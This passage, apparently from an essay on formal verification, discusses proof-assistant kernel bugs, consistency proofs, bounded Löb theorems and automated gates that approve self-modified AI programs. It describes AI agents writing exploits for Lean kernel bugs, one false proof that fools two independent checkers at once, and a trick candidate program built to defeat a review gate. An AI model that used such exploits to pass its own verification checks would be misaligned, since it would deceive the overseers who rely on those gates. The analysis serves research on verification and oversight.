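- It accepts a formula only if the rules of HOL derive it.

If the kernel implements the rules faithfully, the claim about "0 = 1" is equivalent to the consistency of HOL, so HOL cannot prove it. The other claim is that the kernel, a short program, faithfully implements a list of rules. This could be true even if the rules were inconsistent, since a faithful kernel would then accept contradictions. Neither Gödel's theorem nor Rice's theorem prevents HOL from proving this claim. Rice's theorem doesn't apply because the claim concerns one program, not all programs.

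The MetaCoq project used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, to write a checker for Coq's own logic and prove the checker correct. The proof explicitly assumes that all computations in the logic terminate, which implies that the logic is consistent. An older formalisation, *Coq in Coq*, proved termination, but for a weaker logic.

Harrison verified only part of the code. He translated the kernel's functions into HOL by hand, including the one that renames variables when types change, which had worried him most. He left out the rules for defining new constants and types. He also did not model the programming language in detail, though he knew that it let programs alter text after creating it, which weakened the protection around finished theorems. Even so, he thought the work gave real reassurance. Almost all known implementation bugs in HOL provers had involved renaming, and they produced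 contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity, so a proof about the weaker logic also covers them.

### Faults in working kernels

For a long time specialists considered kernel bugs more embarrassing than dangerous. Harrison's slides for the 2006 paper include the view that such bugs occur but are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz and others that he had never seen a piece of work "spoilt by soundness bugs in a theorem prover", though he had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models or wrong axioms.

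This was reasonable while nobody was looking for bugs to exploit. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds one when it is odd. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, accepted the disproof, which exploited an error in how its kernel handled certain definitions of data types. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", and the developers released a fix an hour after his report, according to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

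Further errors followed. The August release notes from Lean (2026) describe several:

- The kernel sometimes failed to recognise a malformed expression when it tested whether something was a proposition.
- It stored the results of earlier equality tests and combined them, so that whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on the order of the questions. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found this with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits.
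- On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data, and an attacker could extend this into a proof of "false".

In September the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which used a fault in Lean's text handling, outside the kernel.

The developers could fix all of these without giving up an axiom. A consistency proof for Lean's type theory would have caught none of them, and Mario Carneiro had already given one in 2019, relative to ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. A proof about the kernel's source code could have caught the errors in the tests for propositions and equality. The proof would also have to cover the software that manages the kernel's memory to rule out the corrupted counter.

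But errors in the rules themselves do occur. Early versions of HOL accepted some definitions that led to contradictions. Paulson (2018), in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, recalls that a devious user of Isabelle/HOL could once get a circular definition accepted and prove 1 = 0, though he thinks users are responsible for their own definitions. Both faults were in the rules for definitions, which the proofs by Harrison and by Benzmüller and Kirchner do not cover. Later work on HOL, including the Candle project, extended the soundness proofs to those rules.

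The size of the kernel also matters. HOL Light constructs complicated data types outside its kernel from simpler definitions, so an error in that construction can only cause a proof to fail. Lean's kernel handles these types directly, and the Collatz disproof was accepted through that part of the kernel.

### What a self-certificate is worth

Harrison considers whether a bug in HOL Light might have allowed his proofs to pass, which is a practical version of the worry that an inconsistent theory would also certify itself. He replies that a bug nobody had noticed in any other use of the program would be unlikely to show up in exactly this proof.

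That is persuasive when a person has built the proof step by step along a familiar argument. It is much less persuasive when a program has found the proof by searching for anything the kernel will accept, because such a search may well find a proof that passes only because of a bug in the kernel.

A reader can also judge the argument directly, because the one-individual model is simple enough to follow on paper. Anyone who follows it has grounds to believe that the infinity-free logic is consistent, whether or not Isabelle's kernel accepts the proof. Paulson recommends legible formal proofs in general. In a separate mailing-list discussion with Makarius, a contributor remarked that a determined sceptic would see even a complete self-verification as thousands more lines of code.

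The proofs that assume more than they certify have a different weakness. Paulson (2021), in *Do Gödel's incompleteness theorems matter?*, sees no difficulty in adding an axiom that implies a system's consistency, since people would not use the system if they did not already believe it consistent. That is a good reason for a working mathematician to accept the axiom, but it also means that the resulting certificate adds little to the trust they already had. Harrison's proof does give someone who doubts HOL a check that the complicated rules for substitution and renaming do what they should.

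The logician Dan Willard constructed consistent theories of arithmetic that are weak enough to escape Gödel's theorem and prove their own consistency. They treat subtraction and division as basic, and they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product, which Gödel's argument requires. This is a serious limitation for a verifier, since even a simple estimate of how long a program runs uses multiplication freely. The self-proof also adds little reassurance, because Willard includes the consistency statement as an axiom that refers to the theory containing it, and then shows from outside, with stronger assumptions, that the theory remains consistent with the axiom added.

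### Checkers that check each other

A separate program can recheck a proof more convincingly than the program that first accepted it. HOL Light can write out its proofs in full, so Isabelle/HOL, whose code is quite different, could recheck Harrison's consistency proofs. Mark Adams wrote HOL Zero, another small HOL prover, partly for this purpose. Candle, a version of HOL Light, goes further because its developers used HOL4, a different HOL prover, to verify it down to its machine code.

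Lean has several independent kernels. *Lean4Lean* (2026) presents one written in Lean itself, which runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Because this kernel is written in Lean, its developers can also prove theorems about it in Lean, though that work is unfinished. In a June presentation, Lean's developers recommended using several kernels because disagreement between them exposes bugs "that neither would catch alone".

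The following month, both Lean and nanoda, an independent Lean checker, accepted the false Collatz disproof, as Paulson reported in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog Machine Logic. According to the Lean release notes, nanoda did not have the same bug as Lean, but Kumar had shown that a single proof could exploit Lean's error and an unrelated one in nanoda. Nanoda also accepted a false proof based on the faulty test for propositions, although it rejected both exploits of the equality test. Cross-checking works well against accidental errors because two programs rarely fail in the same place, but a prover that can study both checkers may find an error to exploit in each.

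Cross-checking also doesn't test whether the axioms are consistent. If higher-order logic were inconsistent, HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL could all accept the same contradiction while correctly implementing the logic.

Within a fixed set of axioms, one checker can still approve another. Jared Davis's prover Milawa starts with a small, simple checker and uses it to prove that a more capable one accepts only formulas that the original rules could also derive. Milawa then switches to the new checker and repeats the process with increasingly capable ones. Löb's theorem does not block this, because the old checker has to prove only that the original rules could derive whatever its successor accepts, not that it is true. Davis designed the system to accept that proof as sufficient. The successor gains no new theorems, but it can take much larger steps, so proofs that would be impractically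 long for the original checker become short enough to run.

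## A theory that rules out its own short contradictions

Proof length also affects what a theory can prove about its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns contradictions of every length, including those too long for any computer to write down. A user of a theory T might accept a weaker guarantee that T has no contradiction short enough for anyone to reach. Let Con<sub>T</sub>(n) be the statement "no proof of a contradiction in T is at most n bits long".

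If T is consistent, it proves this statement for each particular n. Only finitely many strings have n bits or fewer, so a proof in T can go through them case by case and show that none is a proof of 0 = 1. For any fixed n, the remaining limit is therefore computational, since there are about 2<sup>n</sup> strings to check. For n = 1,000, which is a few lines of text, that is more than 10<sup>301</sup> strings.

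Does T have a shorter proof? According to Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, the question goes back to Gödel himself. The logician Harvey Friedman put it in its modern form in 1979 and proved a lower bound, and Pavel Pudlák later found a matching kind of upper bound. Pudlák (2017), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, states both:

- The shortest T-proof of Con<sub>T</sub>(n) has length at least n<sup>ε</sup>, for some ε above 0 that depends on T. This holds for every consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic and axioms that a machine can recognise quickly.
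- If T also has finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences of its objects (logicians call such a theory sequential), it has a proof of Con<sub>T</sub>(n) whose length is polynomial in n. The same is true of Peano arithmetic and of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice.

If the polynomial were n³, T could rule out all contradictions of up to 1,000 bits with a proof of a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

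### Why the proof can't be very short

Friedman's bound comes from a version of Gödel's sentence with a length limit. Let G<sub>n</sub> be a sentence equivalent to "G<sub>n</sub> has no T-proof of n bits or fewer". If G<sub>n</sub> had such a proof, T would be inconsistent, because T could also prove that the proof exists, which contradicts G<sub>n</sub>. So if T is consistent, G<sub>n</sub> is true and every T-proof of it is longer than n bits.

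T can carry out this reasoning itself, but it has to keep track of lengths. Writing out the check of an n-bit proof takes more than n bits. Suppose it takes n³. A short proof of G<sub>n</sub> would then lead to a contradiction in T of about n³ bits, and T can prove the following with very little effort:

Con<sub>T</sub>(n³) → G<sub>n</sub>

Combining a T-proof of Con<sub>T</sub>(n³) with this implication gives a T-proof of G<sub>n</sub>, which must be longer than n bits. The proof of Con<sub>T</sub>(n³) must therefore supply nearly all of those n bits. Writing m for n³, the shortest proof of Con<sub>T</sub>(m) has at least about m<sup>1/3</sup> bits. A shorter way of writing out the check gives a larger exponent. Pudlák eventually raised the bound to m/(log m)², up to a constant factor, for proof systems with a convenient rule for naming objects. In these systems, a proof in T that T has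 no contradictions of up to m bits therefore needs nearly m bits itself. For finitely axiomatised sequential theories in these systems, Pudlák also lowered the upper bound to a constant multiple of m.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Friedman's bound, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains. If T could prove "for every n, Con<sub>T</sub>(n)", then substituting a particular n, which has only about log n binary digits, would give a proof of Con<sub>T</sub>(n) about log n bits long. For large n that is less than n<sup>ε</sup>, so the proof would be shorter than Friedman's bound allows.

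A proof whose length is polynomial in n is still impractically long when n is astronomical. In 2018 the mathematician Timothy Chow asked a logic mailing list about the statement that Peano arithmetic has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than 2<sup>1000</sup>. The statement fits on one line, but Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, replied that by Pudlák's improved bound, any proof of it in Peano arithmetic would need something like 10<sup>295</sup> symbols, ignoring the constant factor.

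### How the polynomial proof works

Harrison's method, the usual way to prove a theory consistent, is to show that every provable sentence is true and that 0 = 1 is false. T can't fully apply this method to itself, because Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent theory of this kind can define truth for all of its own sentences.

But a proof of n bits contains only formulas of n bits or fewer, and T can define truth for those. The definition has to cover deeper nestings of "for all" and "there exists" as n grows, so each n needs its own definition. The hard part of Pudlák's proof is showing that the definition's length is polynomial in n, as are the lengths of the proofs that the axioms satisfy it and that the rules preserve it. T can then prove that every line of a proof of at most n bits is true, and therefore that 0 = 1 is not one of those lines.

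This explains the conditions on T. It has to code sequences because a proof is a sequence of formulas and the definition of truth refers to lists of values for the variables. Because T has finitely many axioms, it can prove separately that each one is true. Peano arithmetic and ZF have infinitely many axioms, but these come from templates, and one argument can cover all the axioms from a template.

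### Checking a stronger theory

Suppose we want to prove in Peano arithmetic that ZFC has no contradiction of n bits or fewer. Exhaustive search still works, but the truth argument does not, because ZFC's axioms concern infinite sets and Peano arithmetic cannot define what it would mean for them to be true.

Pudlák conjectures that for every theory S there is a consistent theory T such that no polynomial in n bounds the length of the S-proofs of Con<sub>T</sub>(n). He models the conjecture on the fact that no theory can prove the consistency of all the other consistent theories, a consequence of Gödel's theorem that he considers more important than the theorem itself.

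Under a stronger form of the conjecture, S needs long proofs to rule out short contradictions in any theory T that proves S consistent. ZFC proves Peano arithmetic consistent, so this would settle the example above. It would also cover the smallest step in the chain of greenhouse agents, from S to S plus the statement that S is consistent. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) distinguishes this claim from the weaker one that S needs such long proofs for some T, since a proof of the weaker claim might not identify that T.

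Pudlák showed that efficient checking is transitive, which supports putting the threshold there. If R can efficiently check S, and S can efficiently check T, then R can efficiently check T. So if every theory could efficiently check the theory formed by adding its own consistency statement, it could also efficiently check the much stronger theories formed by repeating this step any fixed number of times. That would be surprising, though not impossible.

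The weaker conjecture is also equivalent to a statement about proof systems for tautologies, which has no obvious connection to Gödel. A tautology is a formula, such as "p or not p", that is true whether or not its parts are true. A proof system for tautologies is any format for certificates that a machine can check in polynomial time. Jan Krajíček and Pudlák proved in 1989 that the conjecture holds exactly when there is no best proof system, meaning one whose shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those in any other system. If the conjecture is true, as they expect, then whatever certificate format a verifier commits to, another format will allow much shorter certificates for some tautologies.

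Both forms are open, and Pudlák says he has no formal evidence for them. He argues for them partly from experience, since proof systems that allow richer formulas tend to have shorter proofs, and there seems to be no limit to how rich formulas can get.

### Why a proof would settle P versus NP

P is the class of questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. Nobody has proved Pudlák's conjecture, presumably because a proof would also show that P differs from NP, and whether it does is the most famous open problem in complexity theory.

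Like many safety claims, Con<sub>T</sub>(n) can be refuted by a single string but has no obvious short confirmation. If P = NP, a program could quickly determine whether a refuting string exists, and if there were none, the record of its run would be a short certificate that Con<sub>T</sub>(n) is true.

One could use these certificates to build a theory S in which every check has a short proof. Its axioms would be those of some weak theory of arithmetic, plus every true statement of the form Con<sub>T</sub>(n), for every theory T. Each added axiom would include the record that confirms it, encoded in padding that doesn't change the axiom's meaning, such as a long string of "or 0 = 1" with small variations. A machine could recognise the axioms quickly by checking the padding, and S could prove Con<sub>T</sub>(n) for any consistent T by quoting an axiom whose length is polynomial in n. The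 conjecture would then be false, so if it is true, P is not equal to NP. The argument requires only that short certificates exist, not that anyone can find them quickly, so the conjecture also implies that NP differs from coNP.

Friedman's lower bound avoids this difficulty because n<sup>ε</sup> is well below a polynomial such as n². In *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998), Pudlák remarked that logicians could prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems.

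### Extra axioms that cost little to check

Adding an axiom that S can't prove doesn't always mean S needs long proofs to rule out short contradictions in the resulting theory. The axiom of choice is a familiar example. ZF does not prove it (if ZF is consistent), but Gödel showed how to turn any contradiction in ZFC into a contradiction in ZF, and the translated proof is only polynomially longer. If ZF has short proofs that rule out its own short contradictions, it therefore has them for ZFC as well. Monroe proves a general version. If a certain very weak theory of arithmetic proves "if S is consistent, so is S plus the axiom", and S can rule out its own short contradictions with short proofs, then S can do the same for the enlarged theory.

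Pavel Hrubeš found a more surprising counterexample. Take a finitely axiomatised sequential theory S and any consistent theory T that extends it, however strong. Hrubeš constructs a true sentence φ that T cannot prove, although S has polynomial-length proofs that S plus φ has no short contradiction. The sentence amounts to this:

"If T has a proof of me of length x, then S has a refutation of me of length at most 2<sup>x</sup>."

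Suppose S plus φ had a contradiction of about n bits. S would then have a refutation of φ of about the same length. S can check by brute force that T has no proof of φ shorter than log n bits, since there are only about n candidates. Any T-proof of φ is therefore long enough for the limit 2<sup>x</sup> to be at least n, so the refutation is within the limit and φ is true. S now has both a proof and a refutation of φ, which together give a contradiction in S of polynomial length. But S has a short proof that no such contradiction exists.

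In the first version of his paper, Monroe proposed that the cases with short proofs are exactly those where a weak theory of arithmetic can prove that if S is consistent, it remains so when the axiom is added. In the current version, he refutes this proposal using Hrubeš's construction.

Hrubeš's sentence is contrived, but *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) gives a more natural example. Peano arithmetic is the union of an infinite series of weaker theories, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its slow consistency statement asserts that, for every x, the theory numbered x is consistent if a certain function has a value at x. The function grows so fast that Peano arithmetic cannot prove it has a value for every x. Peano arithmetic doesn't prove the slow consistency statement either, yet it has short proofs that the theory formed by adding that statement has no short contradictions.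 Freund and Pakhomov also show that their method fails for the ordinary consistency statement, so it does not count against Pudlák's conjecture.

If the conjecture is true, however, a theory can have the same theorems as S and still be unable to check itself efficiently. Let T be a theory that S can't check efficiently, and add to S, for every string, an axiom stating that the string is not a T-proof of a contradiction. S could already prove each of these axioms by examining the string, so adding them yields no new theorems. But ruling out contradictions from the enlarged list of axioms amounts to ruling out contradictions in T. Equal proof strength therefore doesn't guarantee an efficient check, because efficiency also depends on how the axioms are listed.

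Monroe proposes a family of theories that S may be unable to check efficiently. Each consists of a weak theory of arithmetic plus an axiom giving the exact Busy Beaver number for some k, which is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with k states takes. Anyone who knew that number could decide whether any k-state machine halts by running it for that many steps. If S has any true extension that it can't check efficiently, then for every large enough k, it also can't efficiently check the theory with the Busy Beaver number for k.

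### What the cheap certificate is worth

Ordinary theories such as Peano arithmetic and ZF can prove that none of their own proofs of length n or less leads to a contradiction, and the length of that proof grows only polynomially with n. When a theory instead checks a stronger theory that proves it consistent, the length of the proof probably has no polynomial bound. Unfortunately, a theory's proof about itself is also the less informative of the two.

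Suppose that T has an unnoticed contradiction 500 bits long. Pudlák's proof that T has no contradiction of up to 1,000 bits is still a valid derivation in T, because it reasons from T's axioms without checking individual strings. The proof is therefore the same whether or not T is consistent. An exhaustive search by a program that only checks proofs would find the contradiction, but the user gives up that search to keep the amount of work polynomial.

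A sceptic who trusts only a weaker theory S would learn something from an S-proof of Con<sub>T</sub>(n), but Pudlák expects such proofs to be too long in general.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Someone who does trust T can still use a bounded check. In the greenhouse example, Löb's theorem prevented A from proving "if T proves that this schedule works, then it works". Now suppose that B considers only proofs of n bits or fewer, and that Pudlák's method applies to T. The method shows that every line of such a proof is true, which is a stronger result than consistency. A can therefore prove, for each schedule on the list, that the schedule keeps the greenhouse warm if B finds a proof that it does. A's proof needs no extra axioms and has polynomial length.

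T can't do this with much shorter proofs, though. Repeating the proof of Löb's theorem while keeping track of lengths shows that a very short proof of "if T proves X in n bits, then X" can be turned into a proof of X. So for a schedule that T can't prove safe, A's certificate must have at least about n<sup>ε</sup> bits. A can approve a successor that reads proofs of roughly the length A can write but not, in general, one that reads vastly longer proofs, which is presumably what a designer would want if each generation is meant to outthink the last.

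Andrew Critch turned this kind of reasoning into a general theorem, first in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Let P(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length. Suppose that T proves, in a single proof that covers every large k:

"If P(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then P(k)."

Then T proves P(k) for every k above some threshold. The limit f(k) has to grow faster than the space needed to write and check proofs that mention k, since k itself takes about log k digits to write. Critch's proof follows the steps of Löb's with a length limit on each "T proves", and the threshold is needed because the limits are too short for those steps when k is small. The theorem does not apply to A's certificates for B, because A needs a separate and longer proof for each n. A single argument covering every n would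 need only about log n bits per case, but by the theorem T has no such argument unless the schedule provably works anyway.

Researchers had wondered whether effects like Löb's would occur in real computers. Earlier results about agents that reason about each other's code used methods such as halting oracles, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reported that some readers doubted those results would carry over to finite computations. Critch says in a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, that he could probably have taken the result from Pudlák's work on finite consistency if his agents had not referred to the lengths of proofs about themselves. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019), names formal verification software and theorem provers among the systems it covers.

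His main example is a game in which two programs read each other's code and then choose whether to cooperate. A program called FairBot searches all proofs of up to k characters for one that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other when k is large, although it might seem that each would wait for the other forever. Let P(k) be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs will find it and cooperate, and one short argument shows this for every k. Critch's theorem then implies that, for all large k, P(k) has a proof short enough for both programs to find.

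The same argument applies with "certify" in place of "cooperate". Suppose two checkers each certify the other if they find a proof that the other will certify them. Given enough room to search, both will certify, even if neither has established anything about whether the other is safe.

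## An automated gate that must approve self-modified programs

In the greenhouse example, A knew the rule its successor would follow, but a program that rewrites its own code may propose any change. Developers who allow this usually require each change to pass an automated gate, such as a set of tests or a second AI system that reviews the new code. The gate has to finish running and return "accept" or "reject".

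Brian Moser and colleagues analyse such gates in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They call the current version of the program p and the proposed version q. Every program has a true score that depends only on its behaviour, and q is an improvement if its true score is higher than p's. The gate is a third program, V, which reads p and q and always halts. V is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

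### A candidate that does the opposite

No gate is both sound and complete, even for a very simple score. Suppose a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, and let q be the following program:

1. Run V on p and q.
2. If V accepts q, output 0.
3. If V rejects q, output 1.

A theorem of Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own text in this way. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and improves on p, so V is not complete.

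The candidate q always halts, because V does, but V must still reach its verdict without running q to the end. Since q starts by running V, if V ran q, that would start V again, which would run q again, and so on, and V would never halt.

The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and can take a higher and a lower value. As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Once we fix p, Rice's theorem already rules out a program that decides which programs are better than p. They argue that their proof adds something because it produces an explicit program that games the gate. This adds fairly little, since one standard proof of Rice's theorem builds the same kind of program.

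Moser and colleagues also consider a seemingly easier task. A search program S reads the code that generates a list of proposals, and must return an improvement on p if the list contains one. Suppose the list is one new program followed by endless copies of p. The new program runs S on this list, then outputs 0 if S returns the new program and 1 if it does not. If S returns the new program, it has chosen something no better than p, and if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list. This follows from their result about gates, although they present it as going beyond Rice's theorem. A reliable S would provide a reliable gate, because one could judge any program q by giving S a list of q followed by endless copies of p and checking whether S returns q.

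Random choices don't help either. Suppose V flips coins and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most one third. If V halts however the coins fall, it has only finitely many possible runs on any candidate q. An ordinary program could simulate them all and accept q if V is more likely to accept than reject, and this program would be a sound and complete gate. Hiding V's code can stop a proposer from building the trick candidate, but V still fails on some candidate. A proposer that sees enough of V's verdicts may also learn to predict them.

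### When people trust the checker

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use a similar construction to compare an AI system with the people who rely on it. The system, A, receives a program and answers "always halts", "does not always halt" or "don't know". They define three terms:

- A is safe if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
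- A is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

They prove that no system can be all three. Their "Gödel program" asks A whether the Gödel program always halts. If A answers that it does, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. A safe A cannot answer "always halts", because that would make the answer false, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and has a short proof that the program halts, yet A can never say so. (A more elaborate version of the program covers systems that act at random or sometimes fail to halt.)

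This meaning of "safe" is unusually narrow, since a system that never makes a false claim could still help someone build a weapon. A later conference version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026), replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which describes the theorem better. It also extends the theorem from halting to other properties of behaviour, such as whether a program ever enters a state that its users have listed as harmful.

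People have an advantage over A only because they assume that A is accurate. A could also derive "if A is accurate, the Gödel program halts". People use their assumption to drop the "if", and their proof fails if the assumption is wrong. Another AI system that trusted A could also drop the "if". Similarly, a mathematician could not correctly predict a program written to do the opposite of whatever that mathematician predicts. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they do not aim to show that human reasoning is superior.

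The comparison also depends on A never being wrong. Suppose people believe only that A is right 99.9 per cent of the time. A still cannot correctly answer that its Gödel program halts, but people can no longer prove that it halts either, because this may be one of the cases that A gets wrong. They could find out by running A on the Gödel program, which takes at least as much computing as A used.

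Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a weaker requirement, in which A's probability of answering "halts" only has to be within 0.25 of the program's true probability of halting. For any such A that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which A always abstains. A must still stay within the margin on every program it answers about, so neither theorem covers a system that makes rare large errors.

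### Limiting the number of steps

A gate can succeed if the developers limit what it has to judge. Suppose a program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit for generating each one. The gate can then run every candidate for T steps and compare the results with p's. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure always halts, returns only programs that score better than p under the T-step limit, and finds one whenever the list contains one. The limits can differ from case to case if the gate can calculate them before it starts.

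However, the limited score may move in the opposite direction from the true one. For example, a program might solve ten tasks but exceed the step limit on all of them, giving it a true score of 10 and a limited score of 0. The first update makes it fast on one task and wrong on another. The gate accepts this update because the limited score has risen to 1, although the true score has fallen to 9. After four more updates of the same kind, the program solves five tasks within the limit and fails the other five, so both scores are 5.

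No program in this example tries to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest an occasional evaluation with a much larger limit, which would reveal the slow successes that the updates destroyed. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of these evaluations. For any particular set of programs, some limit is large enough to give the true scores, but no general method can compute a sufficient limit, because such a method would also solve the halting problem.

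### How large the gate's budget must be

The trick candidate fails under a step limit because it has to run the gate. The gate above runs several programs for up to T steps each, so it can take more than T steps in total. The candidate therefore runs out of its own T steps before the gate returns a verdict. It scores 0, so rejecting it is correct.

More generally, suppose V takes G steps to judge q, and q needs c further steps to act on the verdict. If G + c is at most T, q can do the opposite of what V predicted and finish within T steps. So a gate that correctly judges what every program does within T steps must sometimes use more than T − c steps.

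Panigrahy and Sharan prove a bound of this kind. They construct a program that runs A to check whether the program itself will run for more than T steps. If A outputs "yes", the program stops at once, and otherwise it loops forever. If A outputs "yes" in fewer than T − c steps, the program stops before the limit and A is wrong. An accurate A limited to fewer than T − c steps must therefore output "don't know". If A takes longer, it can correctly output "yes", because the program will have passed the limit by the time it stops.

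A gate with a somewhat larger step limit than the candidate can run the candidate to see what it does. Running one program inside another takes extra steps. For Turing machines, the best general method multiplies the number of steps, T, by roughly a constant times the base-2 logarithm of T, which is about 40 when T is a trillion. A gate can answer the question "does q output 1 within T steps?" for every program q with somewhat more than T steps, but not with fewer. This is essentially the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. According to the theorem, for any reasonable time limit, a sufficiently larger limit allows programs to solve problems that no program can solve within the smaller one.

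If the gate and the candidate have exactly the same budget, the candidate falls a few steps short of finishing the gate's computation. This shortfall rarely protects the gate, because one can redesign a Turing machine to do the work of several steps in one, so the candidate can run a faster equivalent of the gate. The gate has no time for the overhead of running the candidate.

With a step limit, the result depends on which of the two systems has more computing time, not on whether they are equal in proof strength.

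The gate also has to use its extra time well. Suppose a gate runs for a year but then accepts every program that contains a certain comment. A candidate can compute that verdict instantly and do the opposite. A gate that spends its time running the candidate avoids this problem, because its verdict is based on what the candidate does.

### Whether halting is enough

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building only systems certain to halt. Their main example is a neural network that performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input. They assume a "judge" program that can determine whether any given output is acceptable. If every input has L bits, a verifier can try all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs and submit each output to the judge. This makes it decidable whether the network's outputs are all acceptable,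 though the search may be intractable. An agent that calls the network in a loop might never stop, so they would add a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps.

Such questions can be undecidable even for programs that always halt, because the exhaustive check also depends on the fixed length of the inputs. For any program P, we can write a new program that reads a number n, runs P for n steps, and prints the password if P has stopped by then or "OK" if it hasn't. The new program halts on every input, and it prints the password for some n if and only if P eventually halts. A verifier that could always tell whether a program of this kind ever prints the password would therefore solve the halting problem. A counter that stops the program after a fixed number of steps makes the question decidable, because the program can then read only a limited amount of input.

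Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita replies to this proposal in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that a verifier can check one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search. But a self-modifying system might become any of infinitely many finite systems, and Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no program can decide which statements are true in all finite structures. He adds that even for a single finite system, the check can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE. He concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once.

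Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only if there is no upper limit on the size of the structures. If the developers cap the memory and running time of every future version, only finitely many versions are possible. The gate can also check each version when the program proposes it, without proving anything about all possible versions in advance. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and objects that the system would have to stop and wait for each check, which would slow the system but is not a logical limit.

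His point about tractability is stronger. Melo and colleagues suggest that limits of around 2<sup>80</sup> are tractable, but a machine performing a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to run that many. Their proposal caps size and running time, which replaces a logical limit with a computational one.

### Supervisors of supervisors

Melo and colleagues also remark that checking a finite computer requires a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita makes a related argument about AI systems that supervise each other. He claims that only an equally general supervisor can fully check a general AI system. If the supervisor also modifies itself, no algorithm can determine in general whether it will remain a correct supervisor after its next change. He derives this by applying Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe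 after a modification. A second supervisor above the first has the same problem, so every finite chain has an unverified system at the top.

The argument assumes that supervisors modify themselves, but developers can leave a supervisor's code alone. The gate that runs each candidate for T steps may need enormous time, but its code is short and need not become more complicated as T grows. A proof that the code is correct would cover every run, however long, much as a proof that a small kernel is correct covers every proof the kernel will ever check. The chain can therefore end in a program that people can verify themselves, although they still have to trust their axioms and hardware.

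Gumbau Mezquita rejects weaker supervisors because they can observe a system on only finitely many inputs. He proves that for any such supervisor there is a sequence of programs that pass all of its checks while misbehaving on some other input. This is a sound objection to relying on tests. But he defines these supervisors as using only the system's behaviour on the chosen inputs, not its code or a proof about it. A short proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as in the earlier example of a filter that blocks every digit.

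### Gates that may reject safe programs

If a gate need not accept every improvement, it can always halt and never wrongly accept a program. Moser and colleagues describe such a gate, which accepts a new program q only if it comes with a proof, in a fixed sound theory, that q is better than the current program p. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine applies the same test to its own changes. But the gate misses infinitely many improvements, because some programs p run forever although the theory cannot prove that they do. If q scores 1, it beats any such p, but the theory cannot prove this.

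When p is known to score 0, however, the gate does not need a general theory. The proposer can submit a complete record of q's run, ending in the output 1, and the gate can check it line by line. The trick candidate now has to run the gate on itself and a particular record r, then do the opposite of the verdict. A record of that whole run has to include the gate's reading of r, so it is longer than r. Therefore r is not the true record, and the gate rejects it. The candidate then outputs 1 and is a real improvement. If someone submits the true, longer record, the gate accepts it. So every program that improves on p has evidence that this gate would accept, though producing it may take a lot of computation.

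Most safety claims do not have such simple evidence. For example, no record of a single run can show that a program never prints the password. The gate therefore has to require a proof, and it rejects a safe program if no proof of its safety exists, if the proof is too long to check, or if no one has found it.

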